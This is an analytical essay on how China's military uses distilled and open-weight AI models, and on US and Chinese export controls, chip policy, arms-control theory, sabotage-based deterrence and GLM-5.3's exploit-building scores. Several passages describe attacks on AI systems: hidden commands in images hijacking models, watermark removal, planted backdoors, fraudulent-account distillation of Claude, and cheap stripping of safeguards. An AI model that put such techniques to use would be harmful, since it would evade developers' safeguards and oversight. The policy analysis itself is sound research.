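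A better example is *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024). Four of the five authors were at Xidian University, and the fifth was at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They had GPT-3.5 solve a set of questions step by step and selected typical solutions that reached the right answer. They then had it solve all the questions again with those solutions as examples, and fine-tuned small models on the results, in some tests using eight solutions per question.

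Eight solutions to each of their 3,235 training questions come to about 26,000 requests. At the prices Li and colleagues list, these would have cost about $50, assuming 1,000 tokens per request and 200 per reply.

The questions came from public tests of arithmetic, dates and simple puzzles, and included no military data. The student models learned to tell whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. But on the four arithmetic tests, where GPT-3.5 scored between 79% and 98%, no student model reached 20%. These scores contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that small models could acquire excellent reasoning this way.

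The student models had at most 355 million parameters, and larger ones would probably have learned more. Still, the experiment is far from tactical decision-making. Cheung also writes, slightly inaccurately, that the researchers corrected weak outputs by hand. Li and colleagues say they selected solutions with correct answers and "greatly" improved the quality and quantity of the teacher's data.

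### A text classifier and two image models

Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to generate training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Police and censors do this work more than soldiers do, so the military connection is mainly the university's history.

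Two other papers in the review describe work much closer to combat. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology distilled an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could analyse live video to help with navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operators. In a 2026 paper, AMS researchers ran a compressed target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

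Neither project needs an American language model. The obvious choice of teacher model is a larger image model that the researchers can run themselves, as in the example of the three ships. Such work would not be affected if OpenAI and Anthropic blocked every Chinese user. The papers with the clearest military purpose are therefore weak evidence that the PLA depends on closed American models.

### Old teachers and misplaced notes

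Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish experiments one to two years after they are done, so the papers mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024. If that estimate is right, the papers show the least that the PLA can do, and researchers may since have trained their models on the outputs of much stronger ones.

That is plausible, but the delay varies. Li and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2024, and it appeared the next month. A team at Guizhou Minzu University published work with GPT-3.5 as late as 2026, when the model was long out of date, so some researchers may choose old teacher models because they are cheap or familiar. PLA researchers have also needed American teacher models less since DeepSeek released R1, because they can save the reasoning it writes out and train on it.

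Some of Cheung's notes do not match the claims they are meant to support. Judging by the titles, three are in the wrong places:

| Claim in the article | Paper the note gives | Paper that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands in pictures of tanks and warships can hijack Western models | A study of attacks on watermarks | A study of military command systems |
| PLA researchers studied how to remove watermarks | A study of text classification | The study of attacks on watermarks |
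| Researchers used Claude to build a classifier | The study of military command systems | The study of text classification |

These look like clerical errors, since the right papers are all in the list. In a more important mismatch, Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case where researchers explicitly set out to conceal a model's origins. Its title and Cheung's own note indicate that it is about planting a hidden fault in a model that several parties train together, which is a different security problem from secretly copying Claude.

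### The indirect route and the replies

The PLA could gain much more from closed American models through Chinese companies than through its own small experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, targeting its reasoning, coding and tool use. The exchanges outnumber the descriptions Su and McMillan collected by more than seven to one. PLA buyers have since sought models from all three companies. If the companies trained on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities may have reached the PLA in models that anyone can download.

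How much they gained is hard to tell. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. Cheung points to a test in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker, but a model could also learn to make such statements from chatbot conversations posted online. The Fudan article argues that distillation cannot supply efficient model designs or replace reinforcement learning, and credits Chinese developers with their own advances in both design and training.

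Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and said the model came from its own innovations. China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers. Four days before the report, the commerce ministry had responded to threats of American sanctions. According to Sputnik, the ministry called the accusations baseless and "AI hegemonism", and said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

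The Fudan article cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor, as an example. A co-founder admitted that the company had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, so adapting it was ordinary, and the company's fault was failing to mention it at launch. The article's complaint about copyright is stronger. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which weakens its position as a defender of intellectual property. The settlement doesn't affect whether the PLA benefits from Claude's outputs.

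Anthropic told Reuters that it monitors use of Claude for violations and that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Losing them matters little for a program that labels social media posts or describes Java code, but far more for a large general model, which might help with cyberattacks that Claude would refuse to assist.

The PLA has also begun to worry that others could copy its own models. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University warned that an adversary could copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, and proposed ways to make the model's public outputs less revealing.

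## Laws and proposals on open weights, chips and foreign models

In May 2024, Michael McCaul and three other members of the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI models. McCaul said it was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. He thought the bill would prevent cases like ChatBIT, which Reuters reported on that November. In 2026 John Moolenaar, another of the bill's sponsors, was leading a campaign to keep Chinese AI out of American companies.

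### Export controls on weights

American export controls cover technology and information as well as goods, as Cremean (2026) explains in a law review article. They generally do not apply to published material, so Meta needed no licence to release Llama, even though the PLA could download it. The ENFORCE Act could have closed this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation said the bill targeted models that make it much easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, while Just Security warned that it could effectively stop American developers from releasing open weights at all. The bill's effect would have depended largely on how officials used the power it gave them.

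Meta lobbied against the bill, and the Foundation took this as a tacit admission that Meta planned to release dangerous models. That inference is weak, because a company can object to a vague power without planning anything dangerous. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it lapsed in January 2025 without passing Congress.

The Act would not have stopped ChatBIT or AVIC's jamming system. Meta released the Llama models behind them in 2023, before the bill existed, and neither model was capable enough to help much with weapons of mass destruction. The Act would more likely have applied to Muse Wonder Full, the 2026 model that Meta thought might pose a high chemical or biological risk without safeguards. Meta kept that model's weights private, although no law required it to.

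In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later if necessary. Monitoring would not have been easy, since the ChatBIT article, published that June, attracted no public attention outside China until November.

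A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights. The rule set up a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. It excluded published weights, an exclusion that a critical essay, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, says left most open-source AI development outside the export control system. The rule also covered only models that had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate of that number is

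6 × weights × training tokens

Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took an estimated 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²², operations. Even if Meta had kept the model closed, it would have fallen below the threshold, which is almost 1,300 times higher.

The exclusion had some logic, because a licence requirement can stop a company from sending a file to a foreign customer but achieves little once anyone can download it. However, it also left the decision to publish entirely to the developer, so a company that could not get a licence to sell its weights to a Chinese customer could still have published them for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule.

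Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes Washington as now seeing geostrategic value in these models. Nick Clegg had made a similar argument for Llama, saying that the world would build on somebody's open models and that they should be American. Less than two weeks after the plan, OpenAI published gpt-oss, which both EdgeRunner and the PLA could download.

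The government has since shown that it has much more control over closed models than over open-weight ones such as Llama and DeepSeek's R1, which nobody could shut down worldwide. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person, even one in the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. It is legally debatable whether using a model on somebody else's server is an export, but the directive cut off access immediately.

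### The argument over open release

Supporters of restriction argue that every open release gives rivals a free base model. The Foundation for American Innovation accepted that the PLA had gained little from Llama, but it worried about what Meta might release next. It argued that each big increase in model scale took about two years and thousands of the newest chips, which China would struggle to get under American export controls. It therefore expected the gap between the two countries to widen, unless an American company published a next-generation model and let China catch up "overnight".

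Just Security's 2024 article argued that restrictions would not work, because Chinese companies already had models as good as Llama and could learn from closed American models through distillation. It argued that restrictions would also hurt the United States, because many countries cannot afford to train their own models and would build on Chinese ones if American developers stopped publishing. Another Just Security article also argued that shutting down American open-weight work probably could not slow China and would help Chinese models spread.

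A practical objection is that to control who gets an open model, its developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads it. A third Just Security article argued that such checks would destroy open access while doing little to reduce foreign risks, and preferred judging each model separately. The leak of the original LLaMA, which Meta had given only to people who applied, supports this. Even perfect checks might have approved ChatBIT's lead author, who ran a laboratory at a civilian university.

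Some criticism of open models is economic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan, has called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this view is mistaken about how markets create value. It recommends that the government keep a mix of open and closed models and abandon export controls that do not work.

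Events since 2024 have supported the argument that Chinese models can substitute for American ones. The PLA turned to DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, and American releases became much less important to it. They still had some relevance, since the "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 was probably a modified Llama. But the same laboratory also asked for a Qwen model, so an American ban on releasing weights would have left it with an alternative that was somewhat less convenient and perhaps somewhat worse.

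The warning that restrictions would help Chinese models overtake American ones is harder to test, because the United States never restricted open weights. Even so, *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* reports a congressional advisory body's finding that Chinese models now lead worldwide usage rankings, mainly because they are cheaper. A ban would presumably have sped this up. But American open models lost their lead even though companies were free to publish them. Companies also need a reason to give away their best work, and in 2026 Meta stopped doing so.

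The Foundation's forecast of a widening gap has not held up well. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The gap can be smaller for particular skills. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cited this finding in their November report and added that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

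The Foundation had made its forecast conditional on better enforcement of the chip controls, but enforcement did not improve. Its more basic worry, that someone would publish a powerful model with serious dual uses, now looks justified. But the company that published such a model was Chinese, and no American law on releasing weights would have applied to it.

### Chips

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the United States can still slow the PLA's progress in AI by limiting China's access to computing power. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, build the country's best models. DeepSeek and others trained their models on American-designed chips, and the PLA then adopted them. If the laboratories get fewer chips, their models should improve more slowly, and so should the PLA's.

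Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has raised a common objection to this argument, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The notices asking for H100s suggest that some PLA units disagree, though many others require domestic technology. But even if Huang is right about the PLA's own computers, the PLA does not need to own Nvidia chips to use a model that a civilian company trained on thousands of them.

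A more serious objection is that controls encourage China to replace American chips. Beijing has told its AI laboratories to use fewer foreign chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. The United States still has a large lead, with about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity against China's 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited by Just Security. Yet Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close to the frontier, partly through smuggled chips, data centres in other countries and distillation.

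Chip controls also restrict pretraining far more than adaptation, because pretraining a large model takes far more chips. Fine-tuning ChatBIT took a tiny fraction of the computation Meta used to pretrain the base model. No plausible chip control would have stopped that project or AVIC's. Controls could have delayed DeepSeek's R1, which the PLA often asked for in 2025, but R1 is now public, so they can only affect its successors.

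It is also unclear how much a delay would hurt the PLA. ChatBIT's makers published their work 16 months after Meta released the original LLaMA, more than twice the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Some of those months went to publishing the paper. Still, a military that is slow to adopt new models loses less when they arrive late. The PLA seems to have become faster at adopting them since then, which makes McFaul and Bresnick's argument stronger than it would have been in 2024.

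They acknowledge that policymakers have incomplete information about how much American chips will help the PLA. They also accept that restrictions may be costly for industry, but think inaction would be worse.

The United States has instead loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips there, and in January 2026 it began reviewing applications from commercial buyers case by case rather than presuming it would refuse them. By McFaul and Bresnick's reasoning, selling only to commercial buyers would still help the PLA, because commercial laboratories make the models it wants.

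Many in Congress want tighter controls, and by April 2026 members had proposed dozens of bills on chips and related technology, but Congress had not passed them. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, from the House Select Committee on China, recommends one of these bills, the MATCH Act. It would have the State and Commerce Departments first ask allies to align their restrictions with American ones. The committee found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite existing restrictions.

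### Measures against distillation

In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. American companies can ban the accounts involved, but Anthropic found that new ones replaced them within hours. Just Security therefore proposed that the government punish the companies behind the campaigns, in three phases:

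1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would require a licence, normally refused, for exports to them.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American AI. The government could then forbid American cloud companies to rent the three companies computing power for training, and sanction individuals who had taken part.
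3. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the companies' American assets and bar Americans from dealing with them.

The plan relies on existing legal powers, so the government could start without waiting for Congress. It also gives the companies a reason to stop before they face the harshest penalties. Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which would hurt the United States more than action against American AI companies, because those companies do little business in China.

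Zhipu's history is a reason to doubt the first phase. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. About twenty months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it did not stop the company from publishing models or the PLA from seeking them. Listed companies can also get around the restrictions by renting computers abroad or setting up new subsidiaries. A rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one would have helped, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

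Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and sanction foreign companies that copy American models through improper queries, according to PixelMind AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad limits on open models, Lawfare reports. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but objected that the campaign went too far if it meant exempting open models from rules to reduce risk.

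These measures might reduce how much Chinese companies learn from Claude, and therefore how much reaches the PLA through their models. They would have little effect on the small experiments that military researchers ran themselves. The researchers at Xidian University and the People's Armed Police needed perhaps 26,000 requests to GPT-3.5, about one six-hundredth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three companies. So few requests are hard to notice, and a unit that trains on answers others have already published doesn't need to send any.

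### Keeping Chinese models out of America

Members of Congress began trying to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government before Congress had given up on restricting model exports to China. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China recommended both measures in a report on DeepSeek, including a ban on purchases of Chinese models by federal agencies and contractors, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Two months later Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had both sponsored the ENFORCE Act, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, it would stop agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

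A main complaint in the 2025 report was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. That is a good reason to keep the DeepSeek app off government phones, but it does not apply to weights downloaded to a private server, which do not transmit data by themselves. In their joint report of November 2026, the two House committees focused more on how the models behave and how heavily American companies depend on them.

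The committees compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be worse, because a company can download one, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

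The comparison is right about tracing but less convincing about dependence. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms or Beijing forbids new releases, and replacing it doesn't require removing equipment from phone masts. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work, but Hisham Mohamed of Scale AI wrote in the same month that models are swapped every few months anyway.

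The joint report's 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Enforcing the bar would require the bill of materials, but officials would still have to decide which models count as Chinese. DeepSeek made its distilled version of Llama 3.3 by further training an American model, and the American company Cursor made Composer 2 by further training a Chinese one.

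A ban of this kind would not affect the PLA, but it would narrow the choice of models for American defense contractors. DeepSeek's R1 refused far fewer of EdgeRunner AI's test questions than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did, so a contractor might well prefer the Chinese model. EdgeRunner instead retrained gpt-oss-20b. This took extra work, but that seems preferable to having to search a foreign model for hidden faults before using it on a classified network.

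US law already bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy goods or services that a listed company produced or developed, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* notes that this can extend to AI deep in a contractor's supply chain. It is less clear how the law would treat a listed company's free model if an American contractor downloaded and retrained it, since nobody would have paid the company.

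The committees recognise that bans alone would leave companies with few cheap options. They found that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance customers want, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". On the day they published the report, the two chairmen urged President Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

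If the American alternative is also open-weight, the PLA will be able to download it. In 2024 McCaul used that possibility to argue for export controls. In 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security Committee's chairman, wanted the government to help produce American open-weight models.

### Beijing's controls on its own models

China may also limit overseas access to its best models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The report relied on three unnamed people, who said officials had not settled the scope of any limits. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers of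 basic open tools only have to file a notice, while the most sensitive models stay private or inside China.

The ministry confirmed part of this on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts technology that is already public and foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and other online services. New open-source exports would get simplified licences. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, and a social media account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going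 global* (2026).

Judging by the draft, reports of a coming ban on foreign access are exaggerated. The draft would let Beijing stop a particular release, but Beijing seems to expect most to go ahead. Its approach differs from both American attempts to control models directly.

| Measure | Weights already public | Unpublished weights | Use through an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (abandoned in May) | Exempt | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
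| US directive on two Claude models, June 2026 (since eased) | None existed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Exempt | Controlled if they contain restricted technology, with simpler licences for open release | Exempt |

The Chinese draft is the only one of the three that would give officials a say before a developer publishes its weights. A control has the best chance of working at that stage because nobody can recall a model after its release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*.

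If Beijing used such a power to hold back a powerful model, the PLA could presumably still get it, but American researchers could not download its weights to look for weaknesses. American companies would also have fewer good Chinese models to adopt, which is part of what the House committees want.

No measure in either country would limit what its own armed forces do with open models. In July 2025, RSIS suggested that governments work out shared rules at international meetings such as the REAIM summits on military AI, with voluntary disclosure of state projects and early warning of suspicious military uses. It admitted that binding agreements would be hard to enforce. Early warning would also be difficult. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT from an article its makers chose to publish, and researchers who expect an article to prompt a warning can stop publishing.

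## How far civilian and military models can be told apart

Chinese and American teams started from similar civilian models. They differed in whether the developer had agreed to military use and in what evidence they left for outsiders.

| Case | Base model | Who adapted it | Did the developer allow it? | Main evidence | Control that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | Two universities and the PLA's AMS | No | Journal article | Licence failed |
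| AVIC jamming system | Llama 2 | An AVIC institute and a university | No | Journal article, simulation only | Licence failed |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Scale AI | Yes, on unknown terms | Company statements and demonstrations | Licence held, since Scale needed permission |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | EdgeRunner AI | Yes, the licence allows any use | The company's own tests | No control applied |
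| PLA purchases | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and others | Contractors | Mostly, under broad licences | Procurement notices | Licences set no barrier; effect of chip controls unclear |
| Unit 96941's code model | Small open model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | A PLA unit | Probably not | Journal abstract | OpenAI kept the weights, but the answers were enough |
| Claude Gov | Claude (closed) | Anthropic | Yes, except for two uses | Court records | Anthropic kept both limits and lost most of the Pentagon's classified work |

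In the open-weight cases, a civilian developer had already paid for pretraining, and the military team added data, further training and an interface. Meta's licence restrained only American companies. Anthropic could withhold later versions of Claude, but Meta had nothing more to withhold from a Chinese laboratory that already had the model weights it wanted.

The two countries are hard to compare because they leave different kinds of evidence. Chinese researchers publish papers and PLA units publish procurement notices, while the American evidence comes from company advertising and sometimes court cases. None of these sources measures how well a system worked in the field. In both countries, outsiders learned about the military use from documents, not from examining a model.

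### What arms control theory predicts

States have agreed to limit some technologies that also have civilian uses, such as long-range rockets, but have failed to agree on limits for others, such as drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes this difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer inspections to catch cheating.

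Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise when the technology has many uses and each additional use is cheap. High integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many other military systems or commercial products.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
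| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

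Open-weight models belong in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology's civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart and both sectors use it widely. A hospital and an army can download exactly the same file, and another copy costs almost nothing. Civilian and military development follow the same path until the last and cheapest steps, and the QLoRA experiments showed that conversion can take less than a day. PLA buyers have wanted Chinese models for translation, medical records, programming and command systems, and civilian companies use the same models for similar work.

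Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to end up in the dead zone, but this is a forecast, not a finding. They tested their theory on 24 technologies that can serve as weapons or weapon platforms and deliberately left out those that only support or improve weapons, so ChatBIT, which answers questions about published material, would not have qualified. They also note that states have little to gain from mutual limits on such supporting technologies. Military chatbots may therefore lack a treaty because no government wants one, rather than because verification is impossible.

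States have reached at least one treaty in the dead zone, which includes biotechnology. Most have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, although Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because of its verification problems.

Open release also changes what an inspection puts at risk, which their theory does not cover. Inspections are normally risky because they reveal secrets, but a published base model has none. The sensitive parts are those the military has added, and an inspection agreement would have to cover exactly those, since an inspector would learn nothing about military use from the rest.

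### Where an outsider could look

The public weights are the same for every user. An inspector or spy who obtained the adapted version could subtract the original weights to recover the change, but could not tell from the numbers alone what the change was for. Questioning the model would reveal more. If its answers included a unit's unpublished procedures, its makers had probably trained it on them. Answers about targets would be much weaker evidence of military adaptation, because some civilian models, such as DeepSeek R1, often discuss targets without any retraining.

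Fine-tuning data is often better evidence of purpose. The AVIC team's data reportedly included classified combat logs and weapons inventories, which no civilian project would need. A state would be very reluctant to show such files to a foreign inspector, because they would also reveal what weapons it had and how its forces fought. An inspector would have learned much less from ChatBIT's records, which were collected online.

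Hardware is weak evidence of whether a model is military or civilian. A large data centre is hard to hide, especially from chip sellers, export officials and intelligence agencies, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But civilian companies also use such sites, to pretrain models and serve many users. A military team adapting a small model may need only one GPU, and even the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested would not be unusual at a university.

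Isolated networks are no clearer a sign of military use, since banks and hospitals also isolate sensitive systems. The contractor who installs a model on such a network knows who the customer is, but the model's developer learns nothing about the installation. Even a model on a military network may do ordinary administrative work. The PLA, for example, has requested a model to help with medical records. A treaty that banned language models from military networks would ban that system, but would allow a civilian contractor to use a model on its own computers to plan strikes.

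A model's military purpose is clearest in the finished system. A model connected to a radar jammer has a military purpose, whatever its licence or training data. The operators and the contractor can see this connection, but an enemy would notice only the jamming and could not easily tell whether a language model had chosen the method. Similarly, outsiders can watch NORINCO's P60 vehicle drive without learning what DeepSeek contributes.

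In practice, analysts have identified military use by looking at which institutions were involved. They noticed ChatBIT because two authors worked for AMS, and they found most of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek by looking at who was buying. This method requires no access to the technology, but it can fail if authors leave out an affiliation.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing this kind of technology try to regulate behaviour instead of possession. For example, states could agree not to use AI to attack hospitals, and would then need to monitor attacks rather than software. But other states can respond only after the damage is done, and investigators who trace an attack to a particular open-weight model learn very little about who carried it out.

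### *Superintelligence Strategy* and tolerable military AI

States that cannot verify limits may still try to deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage by rivals is meant to stop any state from making an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI. Rivals might use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre.

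Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang then led Scale AI, which had launched Defense Llama four months earlier.

The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues does not ask states to give up military AI. Alongside deterrence, it recommends keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other "rogue actors", and making one's own country more competitive. It includes military strength in competitiveness, and describes adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrating AI into command and control as "increasingly essential".

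By this standard, all the adaptations in the table are tolerable. Neither ChatBIT nor a model that helps American officers write plans was an attempt at world dominance. This conclusion suits a company that sells military AI, but it is also sensible, because bombing a laboratory over a chatbot for reading foreign news would create a much greater danger than it removed.

The standard is harder to apply to systems that improve gradually. The "superweapons" that Hendrycks and colleagues list include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and AI that could locate all of an enemy's hardened mobile nuclear launchers. Armies have long looked for enemy launchers, and software that recognises vehicles in images is ordinary military technology. That software would become destabilizing if it could find nearly all of an enemy's launchers, because the enemy could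 no longer count on being able to retaliate. Its purpose would be the same throughout, so the strategy depends mainly on judging how well the system works.

A rival would have to judge from outside whether a model is civilian or military, and could get it wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but warns that it risks military escalation. It also considers deterrence more likely to slow AI development than to stop it permanently. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

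Sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) also works only before a company publishes a model's weights. A state can damage the data centre where the company is training the model, but an attack after release leaves every downloaded copy intact.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger in the case of terrorists. They write that open-weight AI increases the risk of malicious use, and they want developers to protect the weights of the most advanced models. Wang's current employer, Meta, still publishes the weights of some models. This is compatible with their view if those models are safe enough to release, but determining that again depends on measuring capability correctly.

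### GLM-5.3 and the case for a capability line

ChatBIT's developers needed a military dataset to turn LLaMA into a model the PLA might want, but GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (Z.ai), could be useful to a military cyber unit as released. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and later published the weights.

To attack a computer, an attacker usually finds a flaw in a program and then builds an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic restricted the model to selected defenders in April 2026. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and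 colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself.

Their analysis was for Anthropic. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, gives the scores in the third and fourth rows below. The first two rows are Z.ai's own results, taken from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | American model | Tested by |
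|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and verifying flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Binary exploitation: full control of a program's execution | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |

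The two ExploitBench results probably look inconsistent because they measure different things. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and showed that ExploitBench tracks several milestones on the way to a finished exploit. Z.ai's score seems to give credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only finished exploits.

GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, since a difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance, but it remained well behind the newer Mythos 5 at building exploits. Anthropic also takes the binary exploitation test as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, because its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero. That test alone is weak evidence, because a model that succeeded 2% of the time would still score zero about 13% of the time if it tried each of 100 tasks once (0.98¹⁰⁰).

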